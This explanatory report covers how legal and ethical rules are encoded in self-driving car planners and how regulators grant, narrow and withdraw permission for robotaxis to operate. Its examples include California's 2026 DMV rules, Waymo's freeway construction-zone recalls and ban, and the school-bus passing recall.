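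ψ = max over *s* of |*V*^π\*ρ(*s*) − *V*^π\*(*s*)|

Seen from the start of the invented trip, the school-zone rule costs a drunk person's car 6 minutes on a 10-minute journey, or 60%.

### What compliance cost in the driving simulations

The simulated city had streets, county roads and highways with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 mph. On each road, the car found light pedestrian traffic with probability 0.8 or heavy pedestrian traffic with probability 0.2, then chose to drive at the limit, 10 mph above it or 10 mph below it. The unconstrained car's value depended on travel time, and the table gives the price of morality on three trips as a percentage of that value.

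| Framework | Setting | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command theory | No speeding | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Divine command theory | No speeding, and below the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance of 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance of 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance of 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
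| Virtue ethics | Cautious examples | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Virtue ethics | Cautious examples that also avoid highways and populated places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The unconstrained car drives 10 mph over the limit everywhere, so a large part of the measured loss comes from obeying the speed limit. On the second trip, the loss from avoiding highways and populated places is 94% relative to the speeding car, but only about 69% relative to a car that obeys the limit.

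The cost of rules about where the car could go was far less predictable than the cost of rules about speed. Adding the ban on highways and populated places raised the cost by about 72 percentage points on the second trip but by just over 2 on the third, a difference that a citywide average would hide.

The rows for divine command theory and virtue ethics are identical. The forbidden states in the first and the recorded examples in the second lead to equally good plans, so the name of the theory matters less than what the developer enters. With duties and a tolerance of 9, the car used up its tolerance by sometimes speeding on the first road of its trip when few pedestrians were about. When there were many, it drove there at the normal limit.

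The researchers also asked seven planning and robotics experts to program the same requirements in two ways. The car could break a speed rule at most once per trip on average, and could never drive at high speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. When the experts used the prima facie duties framework, every resulting policy met the requirements and made the best use of the single permitted violation. When they changed the reward function instead, most policies were either too aggressive or slower than necessary. Development took an average of 24 minutes with the framework and 45 minutes without it.

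Most of the seven experts could not find penalties that produced the behaviour they wanted, even though they already knew how to build such planners. But the group was small, and the task suited the framework, because a tolerance expresses exactly "at most once on average".

### Checking each action before it happens

A runtime filter, or shield, sits between the planner and the vehicle's controls. It checks each proposed action against the vehicle's state and blocks or replaces any action that would break a rule. The planner can be of any kind, including a neural network that nobody can inspect. The shield prevents all forbidden actions as long as the sensors measure the state correctly and a permitted action is always available as a substitute.

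A simple filter checks only one step ahead, which Svegliato and colleagues call myopic. In the school trip example, suppose the zone begins after 5 minutes on the direct route, and only the shield contains the school-zone rule. The planner sends the drunk person's car down the direct route, the shield stops it at the boundary, and the car has to turn back. The trip takes 26 minutes, with 5 spent driving out, 5 returning and 16 on the detour. It would have taken 16 minutes if the planner had contained the rule. On a road with nowhere to turn, the car would be stuck at the edge of the zone.

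Recent work replaces bad commands as well as blocking them. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) applies an enforcer to adaptive cruise control, the system that keeps a set distance from the car in front. The enforcer's model has five driving modes and a failure state. The enforcer changes the controller's outputs, which sensor errors or an attack may have corrupted, so that the safety property holds throughout the run. Following a car in a lane is a much narrower problem than deciding whether a street is open to self-driving, but the paper still treats writing an accurate specification as a central difficulty.

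Rules also change while vehicles are in service. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) describe a system that enforces social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules and lets operators add or remove them. They found that it added negligible running time. A fleet operator that loses permission for freeways overnight could use such a system to stop its cars joining them. However, the planner would keep proposing freeway routes for the system to reject until the planner was also given the new rule.

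### Rules about time and order

Many rules concern a sequence of events. A car at a red light must wait, and may go once the light changes. Temporal logic adds operators such as "always" (written G) and "until" (U) to ordinary logic, so this rule becomes

G (red → (¬enter U green))

Temporal logic can express the rule that whenever the light is red, the car must not enter the junction until the light is green. Metric temporal logic adds deadlines, such as restoring a safe gap within three seconds of another car cutting in.

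Software can check a planned trajectory against such a formula or build the formula into the planner. Building it in enlarges the planner's state. If a rule requires the car to stop at a line before moving off, for example, the state must record whether the car has already stopped.

Some temporal logics also measure by how much a vehicle satisfies or violates a rule. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of the field, calls this quantity robustness. If a rule caps speed at 40 km/h, the robustness of a trajectory can be the smallest value of 40 minus the car's speed along it. A trajectory that peaks at 37 km/h then has a robustness of 3, and one that peaks at 44 km/h has a robustness of −4. The planner can then prefer trajectories that stay below the limit by some margin.

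Precise rules can also cause problems. If a traffic light fails and stays red, a human driver would treat it as broken, but under the formula above, the car may never proceed. On a strict reading, the waiting car even violates the formula, because "until" requires that the light eventually turn green.

A similar gap appears in *μDrive*, a language for rules that switch on when one event happens and off when another does. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) connected it to Apollo, an open-source driving system. One example rule raises the car's maximum speed by 10 km/h on motorways in Madeira in good weather. The rule checks for rain, fog and snow as the car enters the motorway, then applies until the car leaves. If rain starts halfway, the higher limit stays unless another rule cancels it. In the code, Madeira also appears only in the rule's title.

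### Ranking rules that conflict

A car catches up with a cyclist travelling at half its speed on a road with solid double yellow lines. The opposite lane is empty, but there is no legal place to pass. If the lines are a hard constraint, the car follows the cyclist until the lines end. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, put this case to 18 experts on automated vehicles. The experts consistently prioritised safety and were flexible about the letter of the traffic rules.

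Rulebooks express such priorities formally. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed them for nuTonomy's self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it. The designer ranks the rules, but may give two rules equal rank or leave them unranked against each other.

An example in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) ranks clearance from parked cars first, lane keeping and the speed limit equally below it, and comfort last. A trajectory that leaves its lane is therefore preferred to one that passes too close to a parked car. If two trajectories break equally important rules, the one whose worst violation is smaller is preferred. Lower-ranked rules count only if those worst violations are equal.

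This ordering lets the planner choose the least bad option when every option breaks some rule, as when the drunk person's car faces both the school zone and fog. It also means that no rule is absolute. Strict ranking can produce odd results. If one trajectory falls 10 centimetres short of the required clearance from a parked car and another falls 9 centimetres short, the planner must choose the second, however far it strays into the oncoming lane. Designers can soften this with thresholds below which a violation does not count, but someone has to choose the thresholds. Where two rules remain unranked, the rulebook may not determine which option to choose.

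The UK's Highway Code roughly ranks its rules by separating what drivers "must" do by law from what they "should" do. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) uses this distinction in a program that tells a car which rules apply. A "must" outweighs a "should", and the car chooses between two conflicting "shoulds". The program does not check for conflicts, so it leaves the hardest part of the decision to the car.

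### Why traffic law resists formalisation

All of these methods need someone to turn legal text into exact conditions, and even a speed limit leaves room for interpretation. Robohub describes an experiment by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues in which 52 programmers automated speed-limit enforcement. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre, the programmers worked separately on speed data from the same hour-long commute. They had to settle questions that the law did not answer, such as whether a driver who hovers around the limit for ten minutes has committed one offence or thirty.

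Exceptions also make road rules hard to formalise. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021) translates 23 UK road rules into structured English and then Boolean logic. In its introductory example, the duty to wear a seat belt is *A* ∧ ¬*C*, where *A* means that the rule covers a vehicle's occupant and *C* means that no belt is available. The formula omits the exemptions printed in the Highway Code for people with medical certificates and for delivery drivers travelling less than 50 metres.

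The same researchers describe a gap between rules for vehicle manufacturers, which are precise enough to turn into code fairly directly, and rules for drivers, which use phrases such as "due care and attention" that let courts deal with events no legislator foresaw. An automated driving system is a manufactured product that must meet the legal duties of drivers, so its designers have to work with the vague rules. Some duties also have no clear holder when nobody is driving. UK drivers, for example, must make sure that children wear seat belts, and a legislature has to decide whether that duty passes to the car or to an adult passenger.

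Police officers can override the written rules. In Germany, for example, an officer's signals take precedence over traffic lights and signs. A programmer can add "unless an officer directs otherwise" to every rule, but the car must then recognize the officer and understand the gesture. Waymo's car failed at this on the San Francisco freeway in November 2026. An officer may also direct traffic onto a street outside a robotaxi's geofence, and a formula for the officer's authority does not determine whether the car may follow that direction.

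### Translating the law with language models

Translating legal rules by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to use large language models. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 20 rules that German courts had derived from one road marking, the solid white line. A driver may not cross the line to overtake or turn left, but may cross it if it marks the edge of the carriageway. Properly stowed cargo may stick out over the line only in some circumstances.

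The model had to express each rule in Prolog, a logic programming language. The researchers compared three methods and checked the results by hand:

- With 19 worked examples in ordinary English, the model got 12 of the 20 rules right (60%).
- With 19 examples in a more regular, controlled English, it got 11 right (55%).
- With no examples but instructions to identify who may do what, describe the scene, work out the logic and then write the code, it got 15 right (75%).

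The four-step method leads by only three rules, and it failed on one that both other methods got right. All three methods failed on a rule that drivers must not begin overtaking where the lane is too narrow to pass without crossing the line. The model did not connect the narrow lane with the ban.

A correct translation may still be useless to a car. The four-step method reproduced a rule that drivers may cross the line "only in exceptional cases", but the rule does not list those cases. The model also wrote conditions such as "safe distance" without giving a distance. A newer model than GPT-4.1 might make fewer logical errors, but it could not supply a distance that the law does not specify. Zin and colleagues also found that the model often turned "stop until the light turns green" into a permanent ban, and did not consistently establish which of two conflicting rules took precedence. They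 designed the method to work without human help, but concluded that experts must still validate its output.

TR2MTL, an earlier system that translates traffic rules into metric temporal logic, had similar accuracy. It reached 72.91% with GPT-4, according to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025). The two figures come from different rules and different target languages, so they do not show which system is better.

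A car also has to identify which rules apply at a given moment. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and trained a system to label each with the conditions it covers, choosing from 227 labels. The system found about 95% of the correct labels, and about 76% of the labels it assigned were right. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.51 for the best existing method they tested.

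The system retrieves a rule only if all the rule's labels match the scene, so a labelling error can hide a rule that applies. If a roadworks rule is wrongly labelled "night", the system will not retrieve it during the day. The same happens if the camera misses the roadworks.

Jian and colleagues then had the system write out what a car must and must not do in 896 combinations of conditions. It scored 0.73 for obligations and 0.77 for prohibitions, roughly twice the scores of the best alternatives. These scores measure how many words match a human-written answer, which is a poor guide to legality. "Slow to 80 km/h in the work zone" would score 0.875 against "slow to 30 km/h in the work zone" because seven of the eight words match.

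They also installed the system as a monitor in 20 self-driving vehicles from research institutions, during a competition on real roads with simulated traffic. Seventeen of the 20 made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, and more than half failed to give way properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at crossings. Experts confirmed the violations the monitor recorded. The organisers designed the scenarios to provoke violations, so these figures do not measure how often violations occur in everyday driving or among commercial robotaxis. Jian and colleagues suggest that many of the vehicles represented other road users only as objects to avoid hitting and did not record who had the right of way.

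## How legal permission is granted, narrowed and withdrawn

In California, a company may not put a driverless car into service until the state has approved an application describing where, when and in what conditions the car will drive itself. The car's planner must stay within these approved limits, which the state can later narrow.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first allowed driverless testing and deployment in April 2018. "Deployment" means operating on public roads outside a testing programme. The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, the biggest revision since 2018 according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

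### From application to map

The company itself defines the first version of the boundary. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires it to identify the operational design domain and certify that its vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. The company must also list the conditions that the system cannot handle reliably, such as certain weather or types of road. It must explain how the car recognizes bad weather and what the car does if it ends up outside the domain.

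The application must include a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The company must also have tested throughout the intended domain. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum for cars as 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. Waymo's US fleet was covering 4 million miles a week in June, or 50,000 miles about every two hours. A test of that length will catch common faults but may never include a freeway closure at night, so the safety case has to address rare events.

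The department must approve a complete application if it is satisfied about the risk. The permit has no expiry date and remains valid until the department suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up.

A permit of this kind is easy to encode in software. Waymo's first driverless testing permit, in 2018, covered a shaded area on a map, by day and night, on city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits of up to 65 mph, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). An operator can store the area as a boundary on the map and tag every stretch of road with its type and speed limit. Wherever a road falls outside the permitted area, road types or speed limits, the autonomy profile κ leaves out every level at which nobody is driving.

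A company must file a new application to enlarge its domain. It needs approval before it adds a type of road or a geographic area, changes its operating hours, drops a listed condition or raises the top speed by more than 15 mph. It must also update its safety case and, for cars, test for at least 25,000 miles. This approval step resembles the permission gate in the model by Basich and colleagues, with the state as the human authority. A company does not need to apply to stop using a type of road.

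Carrying passengers also requires approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements the April rules leave unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). On 21 November 2025, the DMV expanded Waymo's permitted area to include all of the Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. But passenger service in San Diego still needed the commission's approval, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), dated 14 August, approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for its expanded domain, nearly nine months after the DMV's decision.

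The rules themselves set some of the limits on where driverless heavy trucks, which the state previously excluded, may go. These trucks may use only specified routes that are legal for their size and weight. They must stay off local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, unless the road lies on a direct route between places such as depots, distribution centres and charging stations. In August, the truck drivers' union sued to have the truck regulations repealed. In its account of the suit, the union claims that the department adopted the regulations through a fundamentally flawed process and should first have studied the consequences of allowing 80,000-pound driverless vehicles (Teamsters, 2026).

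### The power to narrow a permit

In 2023, the California DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, barring its driverless cars from every road in the state. The 2026 rules explicitly allow smaller steps. The department may cut the number of vehicles, shorten their hours, require a person on board, or reduce the operational design domain by area, type of road or weather.

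The California DMV normally has to give 30 days' written notice before withdrawing permission. It can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard, which *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as an operating condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete. The department can therefore act before anyone is hurt and before it finishes investigating. It can also immediately suspend vehicles whose automated driving system is under an open federal recall.

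A company facing an immediate restriction from the California DMV has five days to request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have it lifted, the company submits data on how it has corrected the fault, and the department must lift it once satisfied. The department sets no deadline for deciding whether it is satisfied.

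### Waymo's year on the freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways without a driver in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. It added Miami in May 2026.

The first construction-zone incursions that Waymo later reported were in the Phoenix area. On 11 April 2026, a car drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone, and on 19 April the same thing happened five times, according to The Washington Times (2026). On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking closed lanes. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade described his car speeding up among construction signs and lights, with police in pursuit. The car eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

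Waymo paused its freeway rides in May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles with its fifth-generation driving system. The recall was a software update, which Waymo began installing on 16 June, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). The new software was meant to recognize when a car was in a construction zone and to keep cars from entering one.

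Waymo filed its account of the defect with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes, which can occur together: failure to recognize the construction zone and "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The second cause suggests that some cars weighed the closure against other dangers, much as they would a rule written as a penalty. Steering into a coned-off lane for a second or two can be right if it avoids a collision, but a planner needs a separate rule for continuing down that lane at speed. Better sensors would help with the first cause but would not change how the planner ranks dangers.

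The cars returned to freeways in July, and in September Waymo extended freeway service to Austin. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280 in the city, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

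On 11 November, five days after the second incident, the DMV used its emergency power to bar Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in California. The public learned of the order on 17 November. By then Waymo had also suspended its freeway rides outside the state, where the department has no authority.

The department gave weight to Waymo's earlier attempt to fix the problem. It said that the November incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions and were "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to reconcile with the recall report and the November order, which together list 16 entries into construction zones within seven months,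 with a software fix between the thirteenth and the fourteenth. The failure rate is unknown, however, because Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed correctly. Koopman welcomed the order and told The New York Times that it was "more of a firm hand than we've seen before", according to WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

To get the order lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The department has given no timetable for its review.

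### Why the order names freeways instead of construction zones

The order bans the cars from a whole type of road, although the fault lay in how they dealt with closures and police. An order to avoid construction zones would have been much narrower, but to obey it the cars would have had to recognize construction zones, which they had just failed to do.

A freeway, by contrast, has a fixed location. The operator can prohibit driverless operation on every road its map tags as freeway, and the planner will then choose surface streets from the start of the trip. The same restriction also addresses the highway patrol incident, which did not involve cones. The operator still has to settle details such as whether a ramp counts as part of the freeway and whether the map tags every road correctly.

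Checking compliance is easier too. The table compares five limits that a regulator might impose.

| Limit | How the operator can store it | What an inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside an area | A boundary on the map | The car's recorded positions |
| No freeways | A tag on each stretch of road | The car's recorded positions |
| Daytime only | Clock times | Recorded positions with times |
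| No dense fog | A visibility threshold | The same, plus an independent record of visibility |
| No active construction zones | Detected signs and cones, plus notices of planned closures | The same, plus an independent record of every closed lane, hour by hour |

An inspector can establish a violation of the freeway ban from a single recorded position on a freeway with nobody driving. Violations in construction zones are harder to establish because the inspector would first have to find out where the cones stood that night.

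Proving that a car reliably avoids construction zones also takes a lot of evidence. For the department to be 95% confident that the cars miss fewer than one closure in 1,000, they would have to handle about 3,000 in a row without a mistake, if each closure were an independent test (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05). But the real failures do not look independent, because the 16 reported incursions fell on only four dates, with seven on one day and five on another. A layout that misleads one car can mislead every car that follows, since they all run similar software. Three thousand passes through the same few closures would therefore be much weaker evidence than passes through 3,000 different ones.

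If a road agency publishes the lanes and hours of each planned closure, an operator can send them to its fleet as temporary geofences. The construction zones in the June recall were pre-planned, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). After its cars drove into floodwater, Waymo similarly tightened weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix (NHTSA, 2026). But road crews start early, finish late and move their cones, so published closures can supplement a car's own detection but not replace it.

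The simple rule is much too broad because it keeps Waymo off miles of open freeway where nobody is working. It is also too narrow, since it does nothing about roadworks on city streets, where the cars still run. The rule also postpones the hard test. Imposing the ban required only a map entry, but the department can lift it only after judging how well the cars recognize closures and police.

### A weekend closure on the San Francisco waterfront

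Fleet Week, a naval celebration with an air show, draws large crowds to San Francisco's northern waterfront every October. In 2026, the city closed the area to robotaxis from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m., Friday to Sunday. The closed area ran from Lyon Street in the west past Fisherman's Wharf to the Embarcadero, and Lombard Street formed much of its southern edge. Parts of Van Ness Avenue, Bay Street and the Embarcadero were also closed, and robotaxis could not serve the Presidio, a large park to the west, at all.

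When San Francisco restricted where robotaxis could go during Fleet Week, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency said it wanted to avoid congestion and keep pedestrians safe, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis were exempt, so this was a limit on self-driving rather than an ordinary road closure.

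A temporary geofence for the closure needs only a boundary and a timetable, but the closure also affects trips that begin before it starts. A car that picks someone up inside the area at 9:50 and needs 15 minutes to get out will still be there at 10:05. The planner has to predict how long the exit will take, and the booking system has to stop accepting trips before the closure starts.

CBS News reported both that robotaxis would be unable to enter the area and that the boundaries applied to pick-ups and drop-offs. Engineers would have to write these as two different restrictions. A ban on entry would keep the cars out of the crowd, while a ban on pick-ups and drop-offs would still let them cross the waterfront on their way elsewhere.

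### Who should control the boundary

California's cities do not issue permits for driverless cars, and the state rules do not require their consent. A company must notify them in writing of its operational design domain, the public roads it will use, its start date and its operating hours.

Since July 2026, companies running driverless cars have also had to accept emergency geofencing messages. A police officer, firefighter or dispatcher can identify an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. The rules define an emergency as sudden and unexpected, so a festival planned months ahead would not normally qualify. The Fleet Week closure must have been ordered under some other legal power or agreed to by the companies.

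The emergency power is also weaker than the California DMV's April announcement suggests. An earlier draft prohibited driverless cars from operating in the area until the agency that sent the message reopened it. The department's *Modified Regulatory Text Article 3.7 Express Terms* (2026) replaced this ban with a duty to issue a direction to the fleet. A company can meet that duty in two minutes even if its cars then sit in a jam for an hour. The announcement described a stricter rule, under which cars already inside must leave and no others may enter, and warned that violations could lead to permit restrictions.

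San Francisco officials base their case for more control over robotaxis on two incidents. During a citywide power cut in December 2025, robotaxis shut down and the city could not reach Waymo until Mayor Daniel Lurie called personally. Waymo later took responsibility for the failure to communicate. After the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, several robotaxis stalled in traffic lanes, some reportedly because their batteries had run out. Shuttle buses were stuck in the same congestion, and tow trucks took hours to get through. Later that month, Lurie asked the state to tighten its rules. The state now requires companies to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds, which addresses the communication failure more directly than the stalled cars.

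San Diego's city council also called for more safeguards for robotaxis in September (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). In November, local transport officials asked for more control over how the cars operate, citing the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

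The state holds that a single regulator can combine safety requirements with support for the industry, and that the new emergency powers give local officials what they need. The industry likes the predictability, and in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, its representatives describe the rules as a "clear, workable path" to testing and deployment. A trip from San Francisco to the airport shows why a company would prefer one permit. The airport lies outside the city, and even the surface route passes through several other towns. If each town could refuse driverless cars, a single refusal could cut the route.

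This is a good argument against separate permits for every city, but a weak one against short local closures. The cities' strongest examples are crowds, power cuts and blocked streets, which local officials usually hear about first and which end within hours or days. A closure with a published boundary and a fixed end is a small burden on a robotaxi company and is easy to add to a map. The freeway incursions, however, happened on roads that cross many cities, so the state was better placed to deal with them.

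### Boundaries in other legal systems

Germany separates approval of the vehicle from approval of the place. Under its Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, the Federal Motor Transport Authority issues an operating permit for a vehicle with an autonomous driving function. Another authority, designated under the law of the federal state, must approve the defined operating area, a specific stretch of public road space where the vehicle may drive. A vehicle can therefore have a permit but no approved area to drive in. In California, the same department judges both the system and its domain.

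Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally in the locations and circumstances its makers intend. Those limits thus become part of the vehicle's authorization. Passenger services can obtain a separate permit, but the local licensing authority must consent if the service resembles a taxi or private hire car. This gives local authorities a veto that San Francisco lacks. In June 2025, the government planned to allow small driverless pilots from spring 2026 and to have the full system in place from the second half of 2027.

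The United Nations rules cover vehicle approval and leave traffic law and permission to run a taxi service to each country. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, permits the system only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation first limited the system to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h. The later, broader UN rules for automated driving systems do not prescribe one type of road. The manufacturer defines the operational design domain, and the system must recognize when it is approaching the limits of that domain.

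The United States has no equivalent approval before a vehicle goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can require a recall if it finds a defect. States control licensing and the use of roads. In 2017, the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states from setting their own rules on the design and performance of automated driving systems. The Senate never passed it, but later bills have revived the idea. Such a law could put an order like California's in dispute. That order restricts which roads Waymo may use, traditionally a state matter, because of how the driving system performs.

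## School zones and school buses

South Korea has required a human to drive in child protection zones, the streets around schools. Basich and colleagues give this kind of law as their example of a legal limit. When a reporter rode Seoul's A01 shuttle in March 2026, the test driver explained the rule to passengers and took over on entering a zone, according to Asia Business Daily. The shuttle has no steering wheel, so the driver used a separate controller.

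Seoul has begun to relax the rule. In June 2025, drivers in the Gangnam district's autonomous taxis still took control on residential streets and in child protection zones (Daum, *Self-driving taxi service to expand in Gangnam*). That September, the city said it would work with the national government to lift such obligations in stages (Asia Business Daily, *Seoul to Abolish Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*). In August 2026, the transport ministry approved self-driving on every road in the Gangnam pilot area, including the protection zones. But the taxis operate from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. on weekdays (The Korea Times, *Seoul doubles late-night autonomous taxi fleet in Gangnam*, 2026), when hardly any children are walking to school, so the approval provides little evidence about how the cars would perform at drop-off time.

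In the United States, school districts in Austin and Atlanta have asked Waymo to stay away during pick-up and drop-off hours, but these requests had no legal force. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution told Blad that traffic rules for computerized drivers are a matter for state legislatures (*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026).

### Writing a school-zone rule

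To encode a school-zone rule, an engineer needs the zone's boundary on the map, the school's calendar, and either the posted hours or a way to detect the flashing beacons that some zones use. The engineer must also decide whether the rule bars entry altogether or requires a human driver. For any action that takes the car into the zone during school hours, κ returns ∅ in the first case and {0} in the second. Both have the same effect in a robotaxi, because no passenger may drive. Either would stop the car from dropping anyone at the school gate, including teenagers travelling alone.

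The third choice is to let the car drive itself but limit its speed and acceleration. Kakao Mobility, a Korean ride-hailing company, did this when its service expanded into the protection zones. Its cars slow to 80% of the speed limit or less, avoid sudden acceleration, and alert the safety operator before and after entering a zone, according to Money Today (2026). Where the limit is 30 km/h, the cars drive at no more than 24 km/h. Human drivers may still drive at 30 km/h, so the lower limit applies only to the self-driving system.

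Every source of data can be wrong. The table gives an invented example for each.

| Data | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary on the map | The school has opened a side gate since the last update | The car passes the gate at normal speed |
| School calendar | The school has added a make-up day after a storm | The car treats a school day as a holiday |
| Posted hours | Pupils go home at noon | The restriction starts two hours after they leave |
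| Flashing beacon | The lamp has failed, or a truck hides it | The car treats the zone as inactive |
| List of bus stops | Roadworks have moved a stop to the next street | The car does not expect children there |

The opposite errors, such as a calendar that still lists a cancelled school day, mostly cause delays. A cautious engineer would therefore apply the restriction if either the calendar or the beacon indicated a school day. Suppose the calendar wrongly shows a holiday on 2 school days in 100, and the car misses a working beacon 1 time in 100. If the errors are independent, both sources fail on only 2 school days in 10,000. But if the beacon runs on a timer set from the same outdated calendar, one mistake makes both fail, and the car misses at least 2 school days in 100.

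### Why a school bus needs a different rule

A school bus creates a restriction wherever it stops, for as long as its red lights flash or its stop arm is out, so no geofence can mark the restricted area in advance. A list of scheduled stops would help a car anticipate the bus, but buses run late and change routes, so the car has to recognize the bus and its signals on the road.

The car also has to know the local law. Every state requires traffic in both directions to stop for a school bus on a two-lane road without a median, but Blad notes that the states differ on wider or divided roads. The planner must therefore track the number of lanes, any median and the car's direction relative to the bus, as well as the bus's lights and stop arm.

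The duty to stop for a stopped school bus is an ordinary traffic rule that applies to human drivers too. Blad cites a survey-based estimate from the state directors of pupil transport that human drivers break it 42 million times a year. The question of limiting self-driving arises when an autonomous vehicle keeps breaking the rule.

Buses could make the task easier by sending radio signals to cars, a possibility that School Transportation News' *Autonomous Vehicle Implications* (2026) raises. A car would still need to stop for a bus whose transmitter was missing or broken.

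### The fault behind the December 2025 recall

On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after media reports of an incident in Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). A Waymo car with nobody at the controls had driven around a stopped school bus and past its extended stop arm, close to where students were getting off.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars had a feature meant to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car stopped for a school bus might calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way.

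In effect, "do not hold up a priority vehicle" had outranked "stay stopped for a school bus". The feature existed before September but did not cause this behaviour, because the older prediction software had not brought the two rules into conflict. An engineer who checked only the rules that changed in the new release would have found nothing, because the change was in the predictions.

Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. On 30 October it decided to release a fix ahead of its usual schedule, and it updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped. When Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, all 3,067 vehicles it covered already had the update.

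The recall report links 12 citations and no collisions to the fault. By early December, the Austin school district had counted 20 illegal passes and Atlanta's schools six, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The figures are not directly comparable, because some passes may never have led to a citation, but the gap suggests that the conflict between the two rules was not the only cause. According to the recall report, engineers found the fault while investigating "increased rates" of such passes, which implies that some happened before the increase.

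### Violations after the update

The Austin district's count was 19 when it wrote to Waymo on 20 November, and 20 by 1 December. By late January 2026 it was 23 according to Blad, or 24 according to School Transportation News. Atlanta's count, which starts in May 2025, had risen to nine. These figures depend on cameras on buses, so a district with few cameras could have the same problem but a much lower count.

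The Austin district told NHTSA that five of its incidents happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may not yet have received the update, which took until 17 November to reach the whole fleet. The delay cannot explain an incident on 19 December, when a Waymo car drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus.

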